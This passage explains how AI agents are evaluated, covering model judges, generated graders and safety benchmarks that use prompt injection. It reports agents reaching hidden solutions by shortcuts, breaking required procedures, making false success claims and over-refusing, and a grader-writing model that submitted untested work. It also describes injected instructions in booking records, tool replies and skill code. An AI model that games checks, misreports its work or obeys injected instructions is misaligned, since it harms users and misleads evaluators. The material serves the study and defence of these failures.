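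A pass can also be questionable if the agent breaks a required procedure, even if it does all the work itself. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the right final state but violated the required procedure. Cancelling Dana's trip without asking her first would be an example.

Closing a shortcut is harder than finding it. In one repair, Luo and colleagues blocked the route that an agent had used to reach a hidden solution. Repeating the recorded commands no longer worked, but the solution was still available by another route. They therefore run new agents on each repaired task and audit any new passes by the same standard. If no agent passes, they don't return the task to use, because the repair may have made an honest solution impossible too.

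## When can a language model be trusted to judge a trajectory?

Expert review is slow, taking Vaghasiya and colleagues about 11 minutes per run, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead. These judges vary widely in reliability. Some agree with people on 96% of decisions, but a model used as the only judge of Gaia2 runs passed about a third of the failed runs, and scores from model-graded reruns of LiveMCPBench differed by up to 19 points. Much of the difference comes from the questions the judge has to answer and the evidence it receives.

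### Narrow questions and visible evidence

One of the highest figures for agreement with human judgements comes from *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 842 professional tasks such as repairing a bibliography. Two experts split each task's draft grading rubric into single criteria with explicit conditions for passing. The judge, GPT-5.5, checks each criterion against the trajectory and the files the agent left behind. On 50 tasks performed by Claude Opus 4.8, two runs of the judge differed from human judgements on 3.6% and 3.4% of 941 decisions, for a kappa of about 0.90. The two runs differed from each other almost as often (3.3%).

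Some models judge poorly even with a detailed rubric. Under strict scoring, an agent passes a task only if it meets all the criteria. When Opus 4.8 had a written guide for each task, human graders gave its finished work a strict score of 54%, and GPT-5.5 gave it 52% or 56%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same runs 30% with the same rubric, so it was apparently much too severe. It still ranked the three agents in the study in the same order.

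Other studies also found close agreement between judges and people on individual criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge and people agreed on 95.7% of criteria in 100 runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge given a list of subgoals, but it counted cases that people found ambiguous as agreement, which raises the figure. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read a file. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log, because a judge has to combine evidence from many actions.

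Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested verdicts on whole runs. Their agents receive images from a simulated user and act on them with 511 tools. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees the conversation, the images, the tool calls with their replies, and a list of the resulting database changes. Its prompt tells it to trust the tools' replies over the agent's claims. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same criteria and the same list of changes. These are the majority verdicts:

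| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: succeeded | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts: failed | 2 | 54 | 56 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 86% of runs, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.78 between pairs of experts. The list of changes makes false claims easy to catch. If an agent tells Dana that everything is taken care of but has called no tools, the list is empty. However, the judge and the experts used the same criteria, so their agreement shows only that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, not that the criteria are right.

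### What the judge cannot see or report

Transcripts alone can be misleading. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a model judge 2,160 runs from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. The model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grading on only 56.2% of runs. The benchmark also makes mistakes, so the 56.2% is not the judge's accuracy. Better evidence comes from 11 runs in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. These conversations can end politely, with the customer satisfied. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document or the full transcript.

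A stronger model passed six of the 11 incorrect runs. When given the policy document, it rejected all 11 but also most of the correct runs, so the document mainly made it stricter. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task expected a write call with whether one had happened. The program uses a fact from the reference answer that the judge lacks, but it checks nothing else, so it would pass an agent that cancelled Dana's Chicago trip instead of the Denver one.

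A judge can also detect a fault that its rubric has no heading for. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the judge of an ordering agent that the authors' company built for a Singapore coffee brand. The rubric had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. A keyword search found that 114 of them described problems with the cart or with confirming the order, and the judge had scored 113 of these under brand voice. The automatic check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores, and it reported no failures. The low detection rate in the title therefore reflects the rubric and the surrounding software more than the model's ability to detect faults.

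### How one team improved its judge

The first large test of judges for web agents was *AgentRewardBench*, where Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) collected expert reviews of 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks. They found that the benchmarks' rule-based graders tended to report too few successes. The model judges tended to report too many. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that none of these judges had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of each judge's passes were wrong.

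Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to better judge agents that operate websites. One expert revised it over 32 experiments in three weeks, and the verifier's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7. They informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the gain.

Early rubrics contained requirements that the user had never stated. One task asked for a concert in Nashville and some songs by its performers. The old rubric also required ticket information and web links, so a good run earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without the invented requirements, the same run earned 5 out of 6 and passed. When a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in one step, it also tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. In the final design, the model writes the rubric from the task alone.

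The rubric also deducts points only once for a single mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest last name and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly.

The Universal Verifier also selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, whereas earlier judges read all the screenshots at once or only a selection for the whole task. It scores the run once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots contradict. In one run, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page it had read gave 2.8%. A separate step checks for side effects, such as an unrequested product in the shopping cart. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

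These are the results on 140 runs, compared with two older judges:

| Judge | Model | Kappa | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter, and WebJudge's kappa fell. The judge's design therefore matters more here than its model. But the expert had used these same 140 runs to develop the Universal Verifier, so the table overstates its performance. Identical prompts also gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, so small improvements are hard to distinguish from random variation.

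### Process, outcome and the human labels

The Universal Verifier gives separate verdicts on the process and the outcome. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If the airline's website is down and the agent tells Dana, it can earn full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because her Denver trip is still active.

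People agree less about the process than about the outcome. For a second set of runs, pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.57 on the outcome and 0.45 on the process. Both annotators can check the same end result, but to judge the process they must decide what the agent could reasonably have done at each step and how much a mistake should lower the score. Their process scores differed by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A run counts as a process success at 0.8 or more, so two annotators with similar opinions could easily disagree about whether it succeeded. With that cut-off, their kappa was only 0.36. The verifier's kappa with people on this measure was 0.43, and a much higher figure would mean little when the labels are this uncertain.

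The outcome labels had problems too. Annotators first judged 106 runs without seeing the verifier's results, then read its verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. The published error rates imply that the number of runs labelled as successes fell from about 30 to about 17.

Some of the first labels were plainly wrong. In one run, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but never passed it on. In another, it was asked for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions but missed a cheaper one in its own search results. One annotator admitted giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct. But a confident explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, and Rosset and colleagues did not test whether the annotators would have accepted a false one.

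The paper's main claim is that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, based on a kappa of 0.58 for the verifier and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. However, the 0.58 was calculated from labels that the annotators had revised after seeing the verifier's reasoning. With the original labels, the claim fails, since the verifier's kappa is 0.39 and the annotators' is 0.57. The fairest figure for the verifier is probably between 0.39 and 0.58, because some of the revisions were clearly right.

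One of the team's experts also reviewed 30 *AgentRewardBench* runs that the original annotators had labelled as successes, and rejected eight. With one reviewer and so few runs, the true share of wrong labels could be from about 14% to 44%. Such errors made the judges' precision in that study look higher than it was, because a judge that passed one of these runs would have counted as right. They therefore cannot explain why the precision was low.

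### Judging every step

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can follow an agent's progress step by step. Their 305 desktop tasks have about nine subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. For every step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

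The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the same steps. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

| Question about each step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
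| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

People answered "no" to the feasibility question 15.3% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 85% of steps but have a macro-F1 of about 46. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.9, not far above that. It answered "no" 5.1% of the time, and did so less often the more it reasoned.

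The paper suggests that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion, but people agreed well on both, so this can explain only a small part of the gap. Completion is easier to judge because a finished subgoal usually shows on the screen. Feasibility is harder because, to decide that a menu option does not exist, the judge has to consider menus that the agent never opened.

The judge is worst at deciding which subgoals are feasible, but this doesn't affect the benchmark's main ranking, where people decide feasibility and the judge decides only which subgoals the agent completed. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed all its feasible subgoals, so one wrong judgment can change the result. The judge is right about 94.1% of subgoals. If its errors were independent, about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals would contain at least one error (1 − 0.941⁹). Real errors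 probably cluster in fewer tasks, but the paper does not report how often the judge and people agree on whether a whole task succeeded. The paper's analysis of which clicks and keystrokes make progress is less reliable than the ranking, because it uses one of the judge's less accurate answers.

### Damaging a correct trajectory

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes a way to test judges without human labels. A program takes a correct trajectory and damages it in a known way, and the judge has to say which of the two versions is better. Four of the nine kinds of damage could look like this in Dana's task:

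| Damage | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alter an argument | `cancel_reservation(id="1A")` | Noticing wrong arguments |
| Remove a required argument | `cancel_reservation()` | Noticing missing arguments |
| Insert an invented tool | `verify_trip(id="A1")` | Noticing tools that do not exist |
| Repeat some steps | Looking up every booking twice | Preferring length for its own sake |

The other changes are swapping a tool's name, adding a meaningless argument, dropping a step, altering a tool's reply, and cutting the run off halfway. The judge compares each pair twice, in opposite orders, which reveals any preference for the version that comes first.

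KC has not yet published any results for trajectories, so whether judges notice these faults is still open. The published results are for damaged text answers, with one small and old judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only ten original answers per language:

| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the original | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77% | 66% |
| Same choice in both orders | 63% | 67% | 64% | 48% |
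| Preferred an answer padded with repeats | 7.5% | 25% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The model often changed its choice when the order changed, so it makes sense to try both orders. The results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

The trajectory test may also be too easy. The program alters a text argument by reversing it, so A1 becomes "1A", which looks odder than a real booking number such as B2, Dana's Chicago booking. The judge also sees the correct run beside the damaged one, whereas a benchmark's judge sees only one run. Some alterations also don't make the run worse. For example, if the original run included an unnecessary booking lookup, dropping that step improves it. A more realistic test would swap in other valid booking numbers and show the judge one run at a time.

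### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to estimate an agent's true success rate from its score. Let p be the true success rate. The judge passes a share TPR of the successful runs (the true positive rate, which is the same as recall) and a share FPR of the failed ones (the false positive rate, or false acceptance rate). The share of all runs that it passes is then

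q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Zhang and colleagues call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. It fails when TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information about success. The check on their ordering agent had this problem because it passed every conversation, good or bad.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the judge's TPR was 32/44, or 0.727, and its FPR was 2/56, or 0.036. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 48.8%. The corrected figure is

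p = (0.488 − 0.036) / (0.727 − 0.036) ≈ 0.65.

The paper's finding that even the best model succeeded less than half the time may therefore be due to a strict judge. But the estimate is rough because the sample had only 44 successful runs. The judge's actual TPR could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.84, and that uncertainty alone would put the corrected score between 56% and 83%.

Ma and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on true performance. This holds for strong agents but not for very weak ones. False acceptances and false rejections cancel out at a true success rate of about 12%. Below that, so many runs fail that false acceptances outnumber false rejections, and the score is too high.

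The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time, and the judge passes 73% of each agent's successes. It passes 4% of the first agent's failures but 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincing reports. The agents then score 31.6% and 41.2%. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 40% and 53.9%, which widens the false gap between them from 9.6 points to 13.9.

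*MM-ToolSandBox* has a likely case of this. Here are two agents' scores from three judges:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3.0 Flash as judge | Qwen 3.5-397B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 34.9% | 39.5% | 47.3% |

The two judges from other companies scored GPT-5.4 about seven points higher, but the Qwen judge scored the agents as equal. Correcting the Qwen judge's scores with its average true positive rate (0.932) and false positive rate (0.179) gives 39% for both agents, so the correction does not recover the gap. The sample used to estimate those rates included no runs by Qwen 3.5-27B. To compare agents fairly, experts need to label a random sample of runs from each one.

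When most runs fail, a judge can also agree with human labels on most runs even though many of the runs it passes are failures. On the second set of 106 runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with the revised human labels 88% of the time and passed only 8% of the failed runs. But about 89 of the runs were failures, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. The verifier passed about seven failed runs and 12 successful ones, so nearly four in ten of its passes were wrong.

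## Can a model write the grader as well as the task?

A model can judge every run itself, or it can write a grading program once that applies the same rules to every agent. People can read the program before they use it, and running it takes little compute, but it is hard to get right. To solve Dana's task, an agent needs only one correct route, such as looking up her three bookings and cancelling A1. The grader has to accept that route, the shortcut through `list_trips` and every other correct run, and reject all the wrong ones. Whoever writes the grader must therefore know which features of a solution the task requires and which are free choices, while an agent can solve the task without considering this.

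### Pipelines that write a checking program with each task

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, built an early pipeline of this kind for training agents. A model explores a set of tools, then writes an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases. A program keeps the task only if the function accepts the example solution and rejects all three failure cases. When the model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and now old, 5.2% of its tasks passed.

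Testing the function only on the example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it made the problem of lenient functions worse, because a function that passes everything also passes the example. Some functions even passed an agent that did nothing. After the failure cases were added to the tests, one of the researchers read 50 runs and found no false acceptances. Many runs still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the instruction left out a detail, such as which recent order to return.

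Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, also made training tasks, using a coding agent to build a working copy of a real website, including its database. A model then writes tasks, each with a program that queries the copy directly. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and its monthly price. The program runs that search, which shows that the task is possible. The pipeline stores the top result as the answer an agent must give.

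This produced 7,400 tasks on 149 websites. In a human check of about 30 tasks, 90% could be carried out, but only 76% of the checking programs judged completion correctly. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of correct checking programs could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%. The most common fault was that a reset filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Rerunning the program after a reset gives the new answer.

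*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a test with graders that a model wrote and people checked individually. The model derives the criteria for a task from the request, the rules and a workspace that contains the correct files, and then writes a grading script. One of the 100 tasks is to make a welcome slide for a hotel guest, with a 32-point title and a logo that isn't too eye-catching. Code can check the font size, but a model has to judge the logo. People succeeded on 94% of the tasks and the best model on 41%. If the same scripts graded the people, they can't have rejected much good human work, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both the code and the model judge make mistakes.

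### How good are models at writing graders?

These pipelines all produce or start from a correct answer. In October 2026, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested whether models can write graders without one. They took 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of these, the agent has to make the right function calls, in 80 it has to leave an environment in the right state, and in 47 it has to repair software. The model receives the instruction and environment that an agent would get and writes a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers then run the program on hidden test cases, 4,993 in all:

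| Test case | Number | Right verdict | Example for Dana's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 222 | Pass | The five-call run |
| Valid variant | 1,344 | Pass | The run that uses `list_trips` |
| Ordinary error | 2,629 | Fail | A run that cancels B2 |
| Attack | 798 | Fail | A run that fakes a confirmation from the server |

The score is

TPR + TNR − 100,

where TPR is the percentage of valid solutions the grader accepts and TNR is the percentage of invalid ones it rejects, both averaged over tasks. A perfect grader scores 100. A grader that always passes scores 0, and so does one that always fails. If a grader crashes or gives no usable verdict, that counts as an error, so scores can be negative.

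All 19 models worked in the same agent software. These six include the highest and lowest value in each column:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
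| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The leading models already have successors that may do better, but every model in the study was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The average acceptance rate was 79% for tasks about function calls, 40% for software repair and 28% for tasks about the state of an environment, such as Dana's.

The agent software also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 66.2, the best in the study, in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

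### Graders that reject everything

Yin and colleagues examined task-by-task records for nine of the models. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from graders that rejected every test case for their task, whether correct or incorrect. The low acceptance rates were therefore not the result of graders being somewhat too strict across the board.

A grader that rejects everything also inflates the rejection rate for invalid solutions. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote another 222 graders, and 75 of them rejected everything. Together, the 222 graders accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. Without those 75, the rates would be about 97% and 92%. Most of this model's graders were therefore either good or useless, and those that worked were slightly more likely to accept an invalid solution than to reject a valid one.

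For the same reason, a grader can't be judged by its resistance to attacks alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's graders for the state tasks let no attacks through but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

### The missing look-up

One of the useless graders was for a task from the banking part of τ²-bench, where an agent must submit a credit-card application and record a reason for closure. GPT-6 Astra gave its grader a list of permitted tools, to reject agents that made unrelated changes. The list left out `get_user_dispute_history_7291`, a read call that the task allows. All nine valid test cases contained this call, so the grader rejected each of them as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without checking what the agent had achieved.

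The model tested its grader with a solution it had written, but that solution didn't use the dispute look-up either, so even a successful test would have missed the gap. The test failed because the model had used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment, so the grader could not replay the solution. The model acknowledged that it had never seen a correct solution pass, but submitted the grader anyway.

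Yin and colleagues found similar histories in 16 graders they selected for close reading. In eight, no correct solution had passed during testing. In the other eight, the tests had passed because they used only solutions that the mistaken rule allowed. One grader, for a repair to the web framework Django, rejected any change to a file called `__init__.py`. The model tested it with a repair to a different file, but all four valid test cases changed a file with that name.

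More tests of the same kind would not help, because the grader and the tests come from the same understanding of the task. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in engineering software. In 71 (28.5%) of the failed submissions it analysed, a model's code and the calculations meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption.

More reasoning didn't help much either. GPT-6 Astra scored only half a point higher at high effort than at low effort, though it used all 20 runs on 77 of the 127 tasks that allowed them, up from 4. On nearly all the τ²-bench tasks, it had used all 20 before it wrote the first version of the grader. A pipeline should therefore reserve some runs for testing the finished program.

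A single successful run of the task can matter a lot when a model writes the grader. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two graders for the same retail task, exchanging a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, it carried out the exchange in the real environment and stored the resulting records, and its grader judged all 17 test cases correctly. In the common software, it wrote down what the exchange should look like but never managed to run it, and that grader rejected all nine valid solutions.

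### Six checks for a grader

The study's own labels had to be reliable, so Yin and colleagues first audited the official graders of the benchmarks they used. The examples are again for Dana's task:

| Check | Procedure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the grader on every test case and compare its verdict with the intended one | It rejects the run that uses `list_trips` |
| Repeatability | Run it again from the same starting state | Its verdict changes from one run to the next |
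| Provenance | Link each verdict to the exact test case and version of the grader | A stored verdict comes from an older version |
| Consistent labels | Look for cases that give the grader identical information but have opposite labels | The grader sees only the final records, but should fail agents that cancel without asking |
| Trivial graders | Make sure the test cases expose a grader that always passes, always fails or accepts only the reference | There is no second valid route among the test cases |
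| Mutation | Remove or weaken one rule in the grader and see whether any verdict changes | No test case cancels an extra booking, so deleting that rule goes unnoticed |

The audit removed 45 of the 267 original tasks. It removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Five BFCL tasks had answer keys that contradicted their own rules about optional arguments, and three SWE-bench tasks had graders that misread test reports.

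A pipeline can apply the same checks to graders it generates, as long as it also produces several correct and incorrect solutions. The trivial graders and the mutations help check the test cases themselves. A set with only one correct solution cannot distinguish a good grader from one that accepts only an exact copy of that solution. The variations should come from the task's rules. For the banking task, a program could have added each permitted read call in turn to a correct run, which would have immediately revealed the missing look-up.

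A grader can pass all six checks and still be wrong, because the grader and the labels can share a mistake. The result also depends on how hard the wrong solutions are to catch. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers, built near-misses for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench by leaving out one step or slightly changing one argument. On 33 tasks, the official grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, catching 53% of the near-misses on average. On another 23, all of them airline tasks, an empty run got full marks.

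### When a reference solution is available

VerifierBench does not show how often the graders in generated benchmarks are wrong, because its models had no reference solution, whereas most pipelines have reference calls before they need a grader. Of the 222 graders in GPT-6 Astra's separate set, 76 accepted no valid solutions, 123 accepted all of them and 23 accepted some. Running the reference calls once and grading the result would catch graders like the 76 but could miss many like the 23. It would not catch lenient graders, so the pipeline also needs failure cases like those of Zhou and colleagues.

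A model that sees the reference while writing the grader might copy incidental details. In Dana's case, it could require a call to `get_reservation` just because the reference contains one. Yin and colleagues did not test this. Their tasks came from existing benchmarks, so their results also do not cover cases where one model writes both the request and the grader and builds the same misreading into each. *AutoGym* (2026) instead defines the valid solutions and the grading criteria before it builds the environment, although a mistake in that first plan would still affect every later step.

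Zhang and colleagues tried to improve graders written without a reference. They gave a coding agent a list of the evidence the grader would see, a searchable library of rules from related tasks, and nine principles, such as checking outcomes instead of methods. On τ²-bench tasks, agreement (kappa) between the generated graders' verdicts and the official ones rose from 0.56 to 0.79, with missing verdicts counted as errors. They had used these tasks to develop the method, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which they had not used for development, kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.47. On that benchmark, the improved graders rejected 97% of empty runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

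Extra information was harmful without the principles. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the principles, kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, well below the plain coding agent's, because the graders had more rules and rejected more correct runs.

Some rules cannot be worked out from the task. In one airline task, a silver member books a basic-economy ticket and wants to use her free baggage allowance, which is one bag. The model writing the grader could see the bookings but not the airline's policy. In its first attempt, it noticed that no basic-economy booking in the database had bags, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a grader that rejected the correct booking. With the library, it found that silver members get two bags in ordinary economy, guessed that basic economy allows one fewer, and happened to be right. A pipeline that already has the policy should give it to the model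 that writes the grader.

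## What changes when the test is about safe behaviour?

A safety test often needs two references for each task. One describes what fulfils the request, as in an ordinary test, and the other lists calls or outcomes that must not occur. Suppose somebody has planted a false instruction in the record of Dana's Denver trip, telling the agent to cancel her other bookings too. Researchers call this a prompt injection. Dana still wants A1 cancelled and the cost of the other two trips, so the forbidden outcomes are a cancelled B2 or C3:

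| Run | Request fulfilled | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels A1 and reports $325 | Yes | No |
| Cancels all three and reports $325 | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels only B2 | No | Yes |
| Does nothing | No | No |

Final-state grading would fail all of the last three runs, although only two of them harmed Dana. A grader that checked only for forbidden outcomes would give the agent that did nothing the same score as the one that did the job.

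### Scoring usefulness and safety on the same tasks

An agent can be perfectly safe by never acting, but it is then almost useless, as *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out. Many tests would not show that such an agent is almost useless. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 60% of the core benchmarks it reviewed measure only unsafe behaviour. That share may be slightly too high because it includes AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart so that an agent that refuses everything does not look safe.

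One solution is to multiply the two results. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, scores a run as

r = r_c × r_s,

where r_c is the degree of task completion, from 0 to 1, and r_s is 1 if no forbidden event occurred at any step and 0 otherwise. Only the first run in Dana's table would get full marks. The product doesn't work when the user's request is itself harmful, because no legitimate completion exists, so the pipeline teaches refusal with separate examples.

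The product is also zero both for an agent that does nothing and for one that cancels the wrong trip. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore reports task success, forbidden side effects and over-refusal separately. An agent over-refuses if it stops or avoids a necessary step on a permitted task that it could still finish safely. *BARC-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for an agent that stops and asks the user what to do, which would be sensible if Dana's record contained a strange instruction. Its main measure is the share of tasks on which none of five attempts is unsafe. An agent that did nothing would score 100%, so this measure should be reported with a completion rate.

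It can be hard to decide whether a refusal was justified. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 trajectories and agreed on over-refusal in 83.1% of them and on task progress in 75.6%. Unclear boundaries may also partly explain why Wang and colleagues' auditing model flagged 42.2% of safety tasks as having a major problem.

### AgentDojo's pairs

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built an influential test with paired goals. It has simulated services for office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each of its 97 user tasks has a set of reference calls and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, and so does each of its 27 attacker goals. Every user task is combined with every attacker goal for the same service, which gives

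40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases from only 124 goals.

The reference calls are not the standard for grading. The user's calls show which data the agent will need to read, so the test can plant the injection where the agent will find it. Programs do the grading because an injection that fools the agent could also fool a model judge. There are three measures:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack
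- utility under attack: the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects
- targeted attack success rate: the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met

The agents from 2024 are long out of date, but a low attack success rate can still be a sign of incompetence. Among those agents, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried.

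AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). AgentDojo can also give an agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that the goal is achievable. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool's reply would be safe from injections in that reply but would miss some of the helpful instructions.

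### Tasks built around a set of tools

People designed AgentDojo's goals by hand. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*. Their benchmark, RAS-Eval, draws on 526 working tools in 66 scenarios. Harmless tools such as weather look-ups use real services, while bank transfers and hotel bookings change local files that stand in for the provider's records.

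The pipeline first chooses a random set of 3 to 15 different tools but, unlike TASTE, doesn't choose their order. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a request and the starting files, runs the task, and checks which tools were called. The pipeline accepts the task only if the run used exactly the chosen set. Otherwise the agent has up to five rounds to revise the request, the files or both.

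It can also repair a broken tool's code, as long as the tool's purpose and schema stay the same. This saves good tasks that would otherwise fail. But it also lets the agent that needs a task to pass change the environment in which the task is tested, so somebody should review the repairs.

The rule about exact tools removes vague requests that lead an agent to call nothing. It doesn't show that the task needs all those tools, and a run that cancelled Dana's Chicago trip by mistake would still satisfy the rule.

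Fu and colleagues sampled 200 of the accepted tasks. A second agent wrote 956 conditions for completing them, nearly five per task. It was told to allow for different ways of completing a task, and it ran each task once to test its conditions. If a run seemed successful but broke a condition, the agent could loosen that condition. People then checked a selection of the conditions and corrected 128 (13% of all 956), most of which were too strict. More errors may remain among the conditions they didn't check.

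The benchmark also has 800 attack tasks, 200 for each of four places where an attack can be placed: a tool's reply, a tool's description, the code of a downloaded skill, and the code of a tool. A third agent writes the forbidden effects, such as a secret file leaving the computer, before it writes the attack. It gets up to 18 attempts to make an attack work. All harmful traffic goes to a local server, and the malware is inert.

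### Checking every step

RAS-Eval writes both references in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For Dana's task, two of them could be:

```text
F (call[name] = cancel_reservation & call[args][id] = 'A1')
G !(call[name] = cancel_reservation & call[args][id] = 'B2')
```

F means "at some point", G means "at every point" and ! means "not". The conditions can also refer to the environment. While the agent works, the test software records each call and reply, and the facts about the environment that the conditions mention. A program called a model checker then determines whether each condition holds.

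This can catch harm that somebody later undoes. In the earlier example of a repaired mistake, the agent cancelled B2, restored it and then cancelled A1:

| Moment | A1 is cancelled | B2 is active |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes |
| After cancelling B2 | No | No |
| After restoring B2 | No | Yes |
| After cancelling A1 | Yes | Yes |

The run fulfils the request because "A1 is cancelled at some point" is true, but it breaks the safety condition because "B2 is active at every point" is false. A check of only the final records would miss that violation. On one set of runs, Fu and colleagues found that 94.5% of the attacks hidden in skill code had taken effect, but they detected 20% when they used only the final state of the environment, because the evidence was often gone by then.

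However, the language's conditions cover only tool calls, replies and the environment, not the agent's messages, so they cannot check that the agent told Dana the right total.

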